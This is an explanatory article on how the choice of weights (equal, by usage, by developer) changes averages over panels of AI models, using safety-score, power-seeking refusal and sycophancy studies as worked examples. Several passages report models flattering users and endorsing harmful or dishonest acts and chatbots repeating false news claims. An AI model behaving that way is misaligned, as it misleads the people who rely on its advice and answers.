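# Weighting AI models by usage, capability or risk when reporting an average

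## What an average over AI models measures

Language models are the programs behind chatbots and many other products that answer questions or write text and code. Several companies make them, and the models differ in their knowledge, which requests they refuse and how often they make errors. Researchers who study how models behave therefore usually put the same questions to several of them, score the replies and report the average.

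An average over AI models depends on how much weight each model gets, so the same test results can produce different averages. Many studies weight every model equally, even though one may have hundreds of millions of users and another hardly any. Researchers can instead weight models by their usage, their measured capability, or the harm their failures would cause.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026), for example, measures how often models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others. It tested 24 models, 12 from US developers and 12 from Chinese ones, on 20,664 requests each. One finding is that models refuse requests to seize power from someone more often than requests only to strip someone of it. Most of the paper's statistical tests ignore how widely people use each model, but some weight each model by its share of real requests. Both kinds of test lead to statements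 about what "models" do, and readers need a few definitions to tell what those statements refer to.

### Panel, weight and target quantity

The *panel* is the set of AI models that a study tested. Number them 1 to n, and write yᵢ for the result of model i: the percentage of requests it refused, say, or its score on an exam. The *weight* of model i, written wᵢ, is the share of the total that its result contributes to the average. Weights are never negative and they sum to 1. The general average is then

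weighted mean = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

If every model has weight 1/n, the result is the ordinary average, or equal-weighted mean. If each model's weight is its share of some measured use, such as users, requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the result is the usage-weighted mean. Whatever the weights, the result lies between the lowest and highest yᵢ.

The *target quantity*, which statisticians call the estimand, is the number a researcher wants the average to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on research method, says that researchers must state this quantity in terms that "exist outside of any statistical model" in every quantitative study. "The average refusal rate of language models" doesn't meet this requirement because it specifies neither the models nor how to weight them. "The share of all requests sent to these 24 models last month that were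 refused" does meet it, and also determines the weights, because the average will equal that share only if each model is weighted in proportion to the requests it received.

### Three models and two answers

Suppose that of every 1,000 requests sent to three models, A receives 900, B 90 and C 10. A tester sends each model the same harmful requests, and A complies with 2% of them, B with 10% and C with 30%. Suppose also that harmful requests reach the three models in the same proportions as other requests.

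| Model | Requests per 1,000 | Usage weight | Compliance with harmful requests | Harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.90 | 2% | 18 |
| B | 90 | 0.09 | 10% | 9 |
| C | 10 | 0.01 | 30% | 3 |

The equal-weighted mean is (2 + 10 + 30) / 3 = 14%. The usage-weighted mean is 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 3.0%, which matches the 30 harmful answers in the last column.

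The 14% is the chance that a model picked at random from the three, regardless of popularity, complies with a harmful request. The 3.0% is the chance that a model complied with a request picked at random from all the harmful requests that people send.

Both calculations are correct, but a different model contributes most to each. C supplies 10 of the 14 percentage points in the equal-weighted mean, although it handles only one request in a hundred. In the usage-weighted mean, A gives 18 of the 30 harmful answers, even though it is the most cautious of the three, because it receives nearly all the requests. C matters as much as A to someone who wants to know whether developers in general have learned to build models that refuse, but not to someone who wants to count harmful answers.

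Medical statisticians face the same choice in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups of people, such as the patients of one clinic, to a treatment. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for such trials, distinguishes an individual average effect, which weights every person equally, from a cluster average effect, which weights every group equally. Under the guideline, the choice depends on what the investigators want to know. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* shows that the average over persons equals the average over groups when each group is weighted in proportion to its size. The 14% and the 3.0% are related in the same way, with models in place of clinics and requests in place of patients.

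### The gap between the two means

How far apart the two means lie depends on three things, which a short derivation separates. Write M for the equal-weighted mean of the results. Since the weights sum to 1, subtracting M from the weighted mean is the same as subtracting M from each result first:

weighted mean − M = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − M)

The deviations yᵢ − M sum to zero, so one may subtract the constant 1/n from every weight without changing the total:

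weighted mean − M = Σ (wᵢ − 1/n)(yᵢ − M)

The right-hand side is n times the covariance of weight and result, a measure of whether the two rise and fall together. The average weight is 1/n, so multiplying by n is the same as dividing by the average weight. A covariance, in turn, is a correlation times two standard deviations. Hence

weighted mean − equal-weighted mean = (correlation of weight and result) × (standard deviation of the weights ÷ their mean) × (standard deviation of the results)

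with standard deviations that divide by n and not by n − 1. In the example, the correlation is −0.775, because the busiest model complies least. The weights have a standard deviation of 0.402 and a mean of 0.333, a ratio of 1.206. The results have a standard deviation of 11.78 percentage points. The product is −11.0 points, exactly the distance from 14% down to 3.0%.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a more general identity for surveys that reach only part of a population. The version above is the special case in which every unit is on record. Meng credits Senn with using it in 2007 to compare weighted and plain averages in meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many studies. Meng stresses that his basic identity, for unweighted averages, is exact and needs no assumption about probability, because it only rewrites a difference in other terms.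 The same is true of the version here, so it works for any number of models, even three. The correlation in it describes the panel at hand, so the question of statistical significance doesn't arise.

The middle factor, the coefficient of variation of the weights, does not depend on their units. Raw request counts of 900, 90 and 10 give the same 1.206 as the shares. Survey researchers often rescale their weights to a mean of 1. The square of the factor is then the variance of the weights, as in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). The factor also determines the effective number of models, a measure of how many models contribute substantially to a weighted average.

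Because the three factors multiply, the weights don't change the average if any of them is zero. That happens if all models behave alike, if all weights are equal, or if weight and result are uncorrelated across the panel.

Models do not generally behave alike. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of six models, found that differences between models accounted for 36% of the total variance on one of its measures, on the scale of its statistical analysis. The weights are nearly equal only where measured use is nearly even. Meng remarks that it takes extreme luck for a correlation of this kind to be exactly zero, but a small correlation makes little practical difference. With the spreads in the invented example, a correlation of −0.05 would move the average by only 0.7 of a point.

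The correlation can also have either sign. If C had 900 of the requests and A had 10, the same three compliance rates would give a usage-weighted mean of 27.9%, almost twice the equal-weighted 14%. So a reader who knows that usage is concentrated in a few models, but not which ones, cannot tell whether an equal-weighted mean is too high or too low as an estimate for the traffic. The reader can still bound the error, because no correlation exceeds 1 in size. The gap here cannot exceed 1.206 × 11.78, or 14.2 points.

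Some findings hold under any weighting. In PowerBench, each of the 24 models refused requests to seize power more often than requests only to strip someone of power. A weighted average of 24 positive differences is positive, so different weights could change the size of the gap but could not reverse it.

The yᵢ in the identity can also be a difference within each model, such as the change in compliance when the tester rewords a request. The gap between the equal-weighted and usage-weighted means then depends on whether the change is related to use, not on the level of compliance. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* gives the same rule for a simple difference in medicine, where the average over patients equals the average over clinics unless the treatment effect varies with clinic size. Suppose that a rewording adds 2 points to every model's compliance, so that A rises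 to 4%, B to 12% and C to 32%. Both means then rise by 2 points, the equal-weighted mean from 14% to 16% and the usage-weighted mean from 3% to 5%.

Weights can change an odds ratio even when every model changes by the same number of points. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one condition divided by its odds in another, and PowerBench reports its effects in this form. The odds ratio for the rewording is 1.17 when computed from the equal-weighted means just given, and 1.70 when computed from the usage-weighted means. They differ because a 2-point rise from 3% increases the odds by a larger proportion than a 2-point rise from 14%.

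### Two things called weights

The word "weight" has two uses in statistics, and arguments about averages over AI models often need only one of them.

Survey statisticians use weights to undo unequal chances of selection. Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, illustrate this with the 1967 US poverty rate, officially 13%. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey of American households, deliberately oversampled poor households to learn more about them, so a plain average over its households gives a poverty rate of 26%. Weighting each household in inverse proportion to its chance of selection gives 12%. Both averages are meant to estimate the same quantity, the national poverty rate. These weights, here called selection weights, correct a known distortion, and one can check the corrected estimate against the official figure.

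Importance weights set how much each case matters. The usage weights in the three-model example are importance weights. Nobody drew A, B and C from a larger set, so the 14% contains no distortion for the weights to correct. The 3.0% measures a different quantity from the 14%.

American states resemble AI models more than households do, since a researcher can study all of them and they differ hugely in size. Solon and colleagues discuss research on whether laws that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent raised divorce rates. In one version of the analysis, weighting states by population gave more evidence of a rise than counting every state once. When Lee and Solon left California out of the population-weighted analysis, the estimated effects shrank and came closer to the equal-weighted ones. California had accounted for much of the difference, and one very popular model may have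 the same effect in a panel of AI models.

That research used regression, which adds a complication that plain averages don't have. A regression gives the most weight to groups in which the explanatory variable varies most. Solon and colleagues therefore warn that if an effect differs between groups and the regression ignores this, weighting by population does not generally recover the population's average effect. They advise researchers to report both weighted and unweighted estimates, and to study the differences between groups instead of only averaging over them. PowerBench illustrates why those differences matter. Its models refuse much more in some languages than in others, but the pattern differs from model to model, so the differences largely cancel in the average. A small average bias, though accurate for the panel as a whole, therefore describes most of the models poorly. The differences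 may not cancel under other weights, because an average dominated by one model takes on that model's pattern.

Panels of AI models are seldom random samples, so there is usually no selection probability to correct for. Martorell and colleagues chose their 24 models to balance the two countries, to vary the providers and to include only models whose step-by-step reasoning they could switch off. In most of their tests, they then assume that each model's peculiarities are a random draw from a wider population, and their conclusions are about that population's average. This assumption is common and often useful, but the models were not drawn at random, and the population consists of whatever models one is willing to regard as similar to those in the panel.

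*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* treats its six models as the fixed set under study in the main analysis, and as a sample from a broader population of architectures in a second analysis. The second analysis supports a wider claim, but its estimate of how much models in that population differ is very imprecise because it is based on only six models.

An analyst could build selection weights for a panel if a complete list of eligible models existed. If the list showed, say, twice as many Chinese models as American ones, the analyst could give the Chinese half of a balanced panel twice the weight of the American half. That would correct the balance between countries, but it would not account for how the testers had picked models within each country. Meng explains why the panel alone cannot supply that information, because every unit in a sample has been selected, so the sample holds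 no direct information on how selection relates to the result.

The two kinds of weight can involve the same arithmetic. A tester who sends every model the same number of requests over-samples the little-used models relative to real traffic, much as the household survey over-sampled the poor. If traffic is the target, usage weights correct for this. The survey's target, the poverty rate, was fixed before any households were sampled, but nothing in the design of a test with equal numbers of requests makes traffic the target. The researcher has to choose it, and also has to assume that the test requests resemble the ones people send.

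## Counting every model equally

A researcher who gives each of n models a weight of 1/n has also chosen a quantity to estimate, even if the paper never names it. The result is usually reported in a form like "on average, models did X in 60% of cases". This can describe what to expect from a tested model picked at random, what to expect from language models in general, or what developers tend to build. The calculation is the same for all three, but each places different requirements on the panel of tested models.

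### Three readings of one number

The random-model reading is the narrowest and the one that fits the 14% in the three-model example. It holds for any panel of models, however they were chosen, as long as each model's result is accurate. But people don't pick models at random, and this reading doesn't extend to models outside the panel.

The wider-population reading treats the panel as a sample. It requires a defined population and a way of choosing models that is random, or at least unrelated to the result. A margin of error also requires that the models be independent of one another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what a representative sample of language models would be, and argues that the field has no clear principles for answering. His own experiment uses a deliberately narrow population, consisting of training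 runs of the same designs on the same data. He studied Pythia, a set of small open models, in four sizes with nine training runs each, where the runs of one size differ only in their random seed. Even so, while a certain internal component appeared at nearly the same point of training in every run, its position inside the model varied considerably.

Panels of commercial models are not drawn from such a clear population. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) that few large models exist, so samples stay small. A panel from early 2025 is also, at best, a sample of the models that existed then.

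Under the practice reading, the mean summarizes whether companies that train language models generally release ones that refuse, flatter or make things up. This requires a panel that covers the developers in question, with their models tested as the public gets them. Each unit in the average must also represent a separate decision, because three models built to one plan are weak evidence of three companies' habits. The mean describes only the outcome of developers' practices. König and colleagues warn that comparisons between public models rarely reveal which part of the training caused a difference, since architecture, data and release date all change together.

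### A safety score for 20 models

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 20 commercial models from ten developers between 21 May and 9 June 2025. He wrote ten safety policies, such as a ban on false information and a ban on impersonating real people. Software from his company, Aymara, turned each policy into 25 English prompts designed to provoke a violation, and an AI judge marked every reply as safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 of the 250 prompts after an audit found that the judge had been inconsistent on them, which left 4,520 replies. A human rater checked 226 of these without seeing the judge's labels, and the judge's labels matched the rater's on 93% of them.

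The mean safety score was 73.2%. Individual models ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

The 73.2% average gives equal weight to each model and to each policy area. Average scores by area ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, and without that lowest area the overall mean would be 78.7%. The 73.2% figure is therefore the expected score of a randomly picked model in a randomly picked area. Contreras claims no more than this in the main statement of the result, an average "across all 20 LLMs and 10 evaluation domains", and the design supports that claim.

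In his discussion, Contreras writes that the 73% average "suggests a general tendency toward safe responses", which treats the 20 models as a sample of language models in general. If they were independent random draws, their standard deviation of 10.3 points would give a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 78%. But the models were not drawn at random, and Contreras notes that the panel includes few from smaller or open-source developers. They are also not independent, because 18 of the 20 share a developer with at least one other model on the list. The prompts also limit the claim, because a model that answers 73% of provocative prompts safely may answer a much higher share of ordinary ones safely.

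Reading the average as a description of practice also suits Contreras's finding that protection against impersonation is weak across the industry. The best model scored 45.5% on impersonation, so no set of weights could raise the average above that score. But the scores may be low partly because of how he defines a violation. His policy forbids writing anything falsely attributed to a real person, and he suggests that developers may regard some of this writing as satire or creative work.

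### Flattery in 11 models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often models explicitly endorse something the user has done or plans to do. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts.

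Their main finding is that "AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans". On the advice requests alone, the difference is 48%, and the human baseline is 39%. The 48% seems to be in percentage points, since the article's chart labels each model with its distance from that baseline, so the models' average endorsement rate would be near 87%. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases, where the human rate is zero because the researchers selected posts that people had judged against the poster, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

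The October 2025 preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the same title but slightly different figures, with 50% in the headline and 47% for the advice requests. It also lists the models by version. Four are proprietary: GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic. The other seven are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Three are Llama models from Meta, two are from Mistral, one is from DeepSeek and one is from the Qwen series. The *Science* article reports the same split of four and seven.

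An equal-weighted mean can't support a claim about the answers people receive, though a headline about "AI" can easily be read as one. The mean gives Meta's three models 27% of the weight and OpenAI's two models 18%, regardless of how many people use them. It does support the claim that a model picked at random from these 11 endorses users' actions far more than human advisers do. The headline can also plausibly be read as a claim about practice across developers, since the list includes seven of them. That reading best fits the argument by Cheng and colleagues that companies have little incentive to curb flattery because users like it, which requires evidence from several companies.

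Their own experiments give a reason to suspect that the equal-weighted figure understates how much flattery users encounter. People who had talked with a flattering version of a model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again than people who had talked with a critical version. If that preference draws users towards more flattering products, weighting by usage would raise the average. This evidence is weak, though, because the participants never chose between rival products, and price and convenience also influence that choice. The experiments' main result, that flattery makes people less willing to repair a quarrel, doesn't depend on how models are weighted, because the researchers used GPT-4o for both the flattering and the critical replies.

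The study also shows that counting models equally differs from counting replies equally. The endorsement rate excludes replies that neither clearly endorse nor clearly reject the user's action. On the advice requests, only 885 of the median model's 3,027 replies remained, and the number differed between models. Each model still counts once in the average. Counting each clear reply once would give more weight to the models that gave clear replies most often.

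### Why researchers count models equally

Equal weights have the practical advantage of needing no usage data. Companies disclose little about how many people use each model, and the available counts differ. An equal-weighted mean depends only on the list of models and their results, so anyone can recompute it, and it doesn't change when users move to a new product. But if the target is the share of harmful answers that people receive, a researcher who uses equal weights because usage shares are unknown is assuming that popularity and behaviour are uncorrelated across the panel.

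Equal weights also prevent one firm's product from determining the result. In the three-model example, a 5-point error in the measured compliance of A, the most used model, would move the usage-weighted mean by 4.5 points and the equal-weighted mean by 1.7. In a panel of 20 models, the equal-weighted mean would move by 0.25 points. Equal weighting therefore limits the effect of a bad measurement or a sudden update of one model, but this is a disadvantage if the researcher wants to know what the public encounters.

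Another argument for counting every model equally depends on the research question. Someone who asks how current training methods turn out wants to see many results of those methods, regardless of their popularity. König and colleagues describe studies of public models this way, treating each training run as one observation, the choices made in training as its features, and the test score as its outcome. A run is equally informative about those choices whether or not the model it produced became popular.

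Only this last argument makes the equal-weighted mean the quantity the researcher wants. Missing data and the fear that a few models will dominate the average are reasons to prefer a number that is stable and easy to reproduce, but someone who wants to describe traffic could accept both reasons and still need a different average. The last argument also depends on counting training runs as separate observations.

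### The choice of panel

The people who assemble the panel decide which models get a weight of 1/n, which get none, and how many models each developer contributes. Equal weights still look neutral because no one sets them model by model.

Contreras's results show how much the choice of models can affect an equally weighted mean. Ten of his 20 models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google. Those ten ranked highest and averaged 82.2%, while the ten from the other six developers averaged 64.3%. The overall mean of 73.2% is halfway between because the panel happened to contain ten of each. At the same group averages, a panel with 15 models from the first group and five from the second would have a mean of 77.7%, and one with five from the first and 15 from the second would have a mean of 68.8%. Each would be a correct random-model average for its own panel, so interpreting the mean that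 way doesn't protect against a convenient choice of models. Researchers would provide some protection by publishing a rule for inclusion before testing.

Near-copies make the problem worse. Suppose that the developer of model C, which complies with 30% of harmful requests, also sells it under two other names, and that the tester includes all three versions. The equal-weighted mean rises from 14% to

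(2 + 10 + 30 + 30 + 30) / 5 = 20.4%

although no model behaves differently and no user receives a different answer. C's behaviour now has three-fifths of the weight instead of one-third. Two extra copies of the cautious model A would have lowered the mean to 9.2%. The usage-weighted mean stays at 3.0% in both cases, provided that the copies only divide the original model's requests among themselves.

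Exact copies are rare in published panels, but close relatives are common. König and colleagues note that researchers often call models a family when they share central parts of their training recipe, which is everything the developer controls in training. Contreras's panel includes three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT 4.1 and Amazon's Nova, so those two companies each have 15% of the weight, while xAI and DeepSeek, with one model each, have 5% apiece.

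The obvious remedy is to give each developer, or each model family, equal weight and divide that weight equally among its models. With D developers on the panel, each model from a developer with m models gets a weight of 1/(D × m). The three versions of C then share one-third of the weight, and the mean returns to 14%. Applying the rule to Contreras's scores for individual models lowers the average from 73.2% to 71.7%.

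A tester could also let one model speak for each developer, and the choice of that model matters more than the step from models to developers did:

| Rule, applied to the scores of Contreras | Mean safety score |
|---|---|
| One vote per model | 73.2% |
| One vote per developer, shared equally by its models | 71.7% |
| One vote per developer, cast by its safest model | just over 73% |
| One vote per developer, cast by its least safe model | about 70% |

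Giving each developer equal weight is also arbitrary. It treats a company's models as versions of the same thing, which fits some companies better than others. The three sizes of GPT 4.1 scored between 83.1% and 85.5%, while the three Nova models ranged from 77.4% to 85.6%. Weighting by developer also doubles the weight of xAI's Grok 3, from 5% to 10%, only because xAI had no second model on the list.

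Model families are as hard to count as developers. Cheng and colleagues' panel contains two models from the Llama 3 generation and one from Llama 4. These could share one vote as Llama models or get one vote per generation, depending on which parts of a recipe count as central. If another company retrains an open-weight Llama model and sells the result, its answers reflect decisions by both firms, and someone has to decide which firm's vote it uses. The practice reading at least offers a criterion, since each separate decision about how a model should behave gets one vote. Two sizes of one model with the same safety training would then share a vote, while a model that a second company retrained to remove refusals would get its own.

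### Weights for predicting and weights for describing

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute for years. Research centres run their own climate models, and a common way to combine the projections is to average them with one vote per model. Critics call this "model democracy". They propose lower weights for near-duplicates, because models that share code are likely to have similar errors, and for models that reproduce the past climate poorly. Defenders of equal votes reply that a good match with the past doesn't guarantee a good projection, and that badly chosen weights can be worse than equal ones.

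Both sides want to predict the climate that will occur under given emissions. Every projection estimates that same climate, so the differences between projections are at least partly error. If two unbiased projections have independent errors, one typically 1 degree off and the other 2 degrees, their plain average is typically off by 1.12 degrees. The best weights are proportional to 1 divided by the squared error, here 0.8 and 0.2, and reduce the typical error to 0.89 degrees. If the analyst misjudges which projection is better and swaps the weights, the error grows to 1.61 degrees. Weighting therefore helps an analyst who can tell which models are better, and equal weights are the cautious choice otherwise.

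An average over language models, such as the panel's 73.2%, usually describes the behaviour of the models themselves. Command R's 52.4% and Claude Haiku 3.5's 86.2% are measurements of two different models, not estimates of one true safety score, and apart from ordinary test error they are equally correct. Climate scientists can reasonably give less weight to a model that matches the past badly, but giving Command R less weight because it behaves badly would remove from the average some of the behaviour it is meant to describe.

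The objection in climate science to counting near-copies as separate models applies only partly to AI models. Two climate models with shared code should count as less than two because their errors don't cancel. Two near-identical chatbots should also count as less than two when the average is evidence of developers' practice, since they reflect one decision. But when the average describes the answers people receive, each chatbot should be weighted by its number of users, however similar the two are.

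AI researchers sometimes average models to make predictions, and then they can test the weights. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, had 14 open models judge whether pictured situations were safe or unsafe. They combined the models' risk scores with equal weights and with three other sets of weights based on how much each model's score relied on the picture. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one; guessing gives 0.5. On the data used to develop the method, none of the other weightings beat equal weights. For all 14 models together, equal weights reached 0.686, while weights based on the size of the picture's effect reached 0.646.

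The weights failed for much the same reason as the swapped ones in the climate calculation. On one set of cases, weighting models by how much they relied on the picture gave the most weight to the worst model. The result has exceptions in later tests. For one pair of models, unequal weights raised AUROC by 0.023 on one benchmark but lowered it by 0.008 and 0.019 on two others.

These benchmark results are evidence for equal weights when the aim is to get each case right, because every case has a published label to check the combined score against. They don't show whether a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users should count for more than Command R in a statement about what AI systems do. That statement has no answer key, so a researcher can defend its weights only by stating what the weighted average is meant to measure.

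## Weighting by use: what is counted and who counts it

In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers to questions about the news, up from 18% a year before, according to NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news outlets. The 35% is an equal-weighted mean, so ChatGPT, which received about three-quarters of web visits to chatbots that summer, counts as much as Inflection's Pi, which is missing from the usual traffic rankings. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, by Desmarais for Euronews, reported that popular chatbots "provide users with fake information in one in three answers". Because this claim is about the answers users receive, it should be based on a mean weighted by usage.

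### The argument for usage weights

The case for weighting by use rests on three premises:

1. The claim is about what people meet when they use AI.
2. People meet each model in proportion to its use.
3. Models that people use a lot behave differently from models that they use little.

If 1 and 2 hold, the usage-weighted mean is the right average. Premise 3 only determines whether it differs from the equal-weighted one.

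Premise 1 depends on who is making the claim. NewsGuard usually publishes only an average and keeps the chatbots anonymous. It explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that all major chatbots repeat falsehoods and that singling out the worst would distract from the flaws they share. A claim about the industry's shared flaws concerns developers' practice and doesn't need usage weights, but Desmarais's sentence is about users and does need them.

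Weighting by usage would not be enough to make her sentence true. Every question in the audit concerned a false claim in circulation, so the 35% doesn't cover answers about recipes, homework or computer code. NewsGuard also put each claim to the chatbots in three ways, which count equally in the result: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. NewsGuard says this mix reflects real behaviour, but it doesn't say how often real users ask in each way. People who set out to misuse a chatbot may also choose different chatbots from other users.

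Premise 2 is true by definition when the usage figures count the same encounters that the claim is about. They rarely do, because they cover all use of a product, while a test covers one kind of question. An average for news questions needs shares of news questions, which may be quite different from shares of overall use. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (locaihost_data, 2026), a blog post, analysed estimates of the visitors that chatbots send to 2,429 large websites. ChatGPT accounted for 83.5% of these visitors at the typical university site but only 39.6% at news sites. A blog is weak evidence for the exact figures, but the difference is large enough to matter even if they are quite inaccurate.

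Usage figures are also usually reported for products rather than for the individual models that researchers test. ChatGPT runs several models, and which one a user gets can depend on whether they pay. NewsGuard says that someone who repeats its audit may get different results because of their subscription tier, location, language or earlier conversations, among other reasons. Multiplying ChatGPT's usage share by a single measured rate assumes that the tested version behaves like the versions people use.

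Premise 3 has to be checked for each result. In NewsGuard's audit, ChatGPT repeated false claims 40% of the time, only 5 points above the mean of the ten chatbots, so giving it nearly all the weight changes the average little. The next most used chatbots, Gemini and Claude, can change it because their rates, 17% and 10%, are much further from the mean.

### What one unit of use is

"Use" can mean several things, and each meaning gives a different target quantity. The usage-weighted mean is the expected result for one unit of use drawn at random from all the units in a period.

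| Unit | What a random draw picks | What gets extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person who used some chatbot | Services that people try now and then |
| Visit or conversation | One sitting with a chatbot | Services that people return to often |
| Request | One message and its answer | Long conversations, and programs that send messages automatically |
| Token | One fragment of text read or written | Long documents and computer code |
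| Download | One transfer of a model's files | Small models that automated tests fetch again and again |
| Paying firm | One business customer | Small firms, which count as much as large ones |

Users are the natural unit for a claim about people, but they are hard to count because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude appears in both companies' totals. The shares of users then add up to more than 1. One solution is to give each person a total weight of 1 and split it between the models in proportion to the requests they send to each. A person who sends nine messages to ChatGPT and one to Claude would count as 0.9 of a ChatGPT user and 0.1 of a Claude user. This requires data on individuals across companies, which few researchers have.

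Requests and tokens are easier to log, but a single customer can account for most of them. Suppose 1,000 people use model D and 100 use model E, and each person sends ten requests a day, at 500 tokens per request including the answer. D makes a false statement in 10% of its answers and E in 30%. E's weight is 9.1% whether users, requests or tokens are counted, so the weighted mean is 11.8%. Then one firm connects E to a program that processes 5,000 documents a day, at 3,000 tokens each.

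| Unit | D | E | E's share | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 101 | 9.2% | 11.8% |
| Requests per day | 10,000 | 6,000 | 37.5% | 17.5% |
| Tokens per day | 5.0 million | 15.5 million | 75.6% | 25.1% |

The token-weighted mean has more than doubled, although neither model has changed and the 1,100 people get the same answers as before. The mean correctly describes the text that the two models process, but perhaps nobody reads most of the program's output, so it doesn't describe what people see. If the firm had instead downloaded E and run it on its own computers, a count of downloads would have risen by one.

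*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, uses figures for seven chatbot apps from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. In December 2025, Gemini had about 25 times as many users as Claude, but Claude earned 61% more from its app. An average weighted by users would therefore count Gemini far more than Claude, but one weighted by what users pay would count Claude more.

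### Where usage figures come from

Companies that publish their traffic usually give one round number. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian news report. Google announced in August 2026 that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*. A weekly count and a monthly count can't be used in the same set of weights. Even two monthly counts would mislead, because people open some apps far more often than others. Cohen and colleagues report that on a given day in December 2025, 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly app users opened it, compared with 17% of Gemini's. If the two apps had the same number of monthly users, ChatGPT would still have had about two and a half times as many daily users.

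Most published market shares come from firms that estimate web traffic, of which Similarweb is the best known. According to the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, Similarweb draws on the browsing records of a panel of millions of internet users, data that websites share with it, and public information. In September 2026, it estimated that ChatGPT received 56.4% of web visits to chatbots, Gemini 25.0% and Claude 9.6%, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). These figures leave out phone apps, requests that programs send directly to a model, and assistants inside other products. Shares can also shift when definitions change. Copilot's share rose in March 2026 because Similarweb had begun to include visits to Microsoft 365 Chat, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*.

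Leaving out apps matters more than any of this. The marketing agency Graphite combined Similarweb's web and app data for July to September 2026 and found that ChatGPT had 81.4% of sessions and Gemini 5%. It counted 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, compared with 5.9 billion visits in the web-only data. The definitions of sessions and visits may not match, but the gap suggests that about nine-tenths of ChatGPT's use is in apps. Graphite's figures are hard to reconcile with Google's count of a billion Gemini users. Gemini's 5% of some 76 billion monthly sessions is about four per user, compared with about 50 per weekly ChatGPT user. Either most of Gemini's users rarely open it, or Google counts people whose use Similarweb doesn't measure.

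Other firms count the visitors that chatbots send to websites. When someone clicks a link in a chatbot's answer, the browser usually sends the website a signal showing where the visitor came from, and StatCounter adds up these signals. Its data for August 2025 covered over 1.5 million websites, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT reigns sovereign in the AI chatbot market share*. People who read an answer without clicking a link aren't counted. Clubic's *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre* explains that Grok is missing from the data because its links don't carry the signal.

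The three measures give very different pictures of the same few months:

| Chatbot | Web visits, September 2026 (Similarweb) | Web and app sessions, July–September 2026 (Graphite) | Clicks to websites, September 2026 (StatCounter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5% | 10.9% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% | 0.02% |
| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% | not counted |
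| Copilot | 1.5% | not counted | 1.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.9% |

Claude's share is ten times higher by web visits than by clicks. Perplexity is a search tool whose answers are built around links, and its share is more than six times higher by clicks than by visits.

The weakness of click data became obvious that autumn, when StatCounter's figure for ChatGPT fell from about 80% in September to about 51% in October and below 5% in November. IT之家's *ChatGPT 调整外部链接打开方式引发乌龙，Statcounter AI 机器人市场流量统计出现大幅偏差* (2026) reports StatCounter's explanation that ChatGPT changed how it opened links on computers on 9 October, and visits from it stopped carrying the signal. The same happened on phones on 29 October. Hardly anyone had left ChatGPT, but an analyst who used the November shares as weights would have almost removed it from the average.

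Firms that measure the same thing disagree as well. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at about 79% of daily users of chatbot apps in December 2025. A month later Apptopia, a competitor of Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT's share of the app market at 45.3%, as Fortune (2026) reported. A study covered by Citizen Digital's *ChatGPT dominates global AI chatbot market as traffic surges past 46B visits* found that ChatGPT had 28 times as many web visits as Gemini in July 2025, but Similarweb's shares for about a month later imply a ratio below 6. Similarweb concedes in *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* that no single figure for market share captures the position, because different services lead on different measures.

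OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account, records how many tokens each model reads and writes. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion of these tokens in *State of AI*. Because the platform logs every request under the model that answered it, its traffic shares are for models rather than products, which suits a study of models. Martorell and colleagues used OpenRouter's traffic shares for PowerBench.

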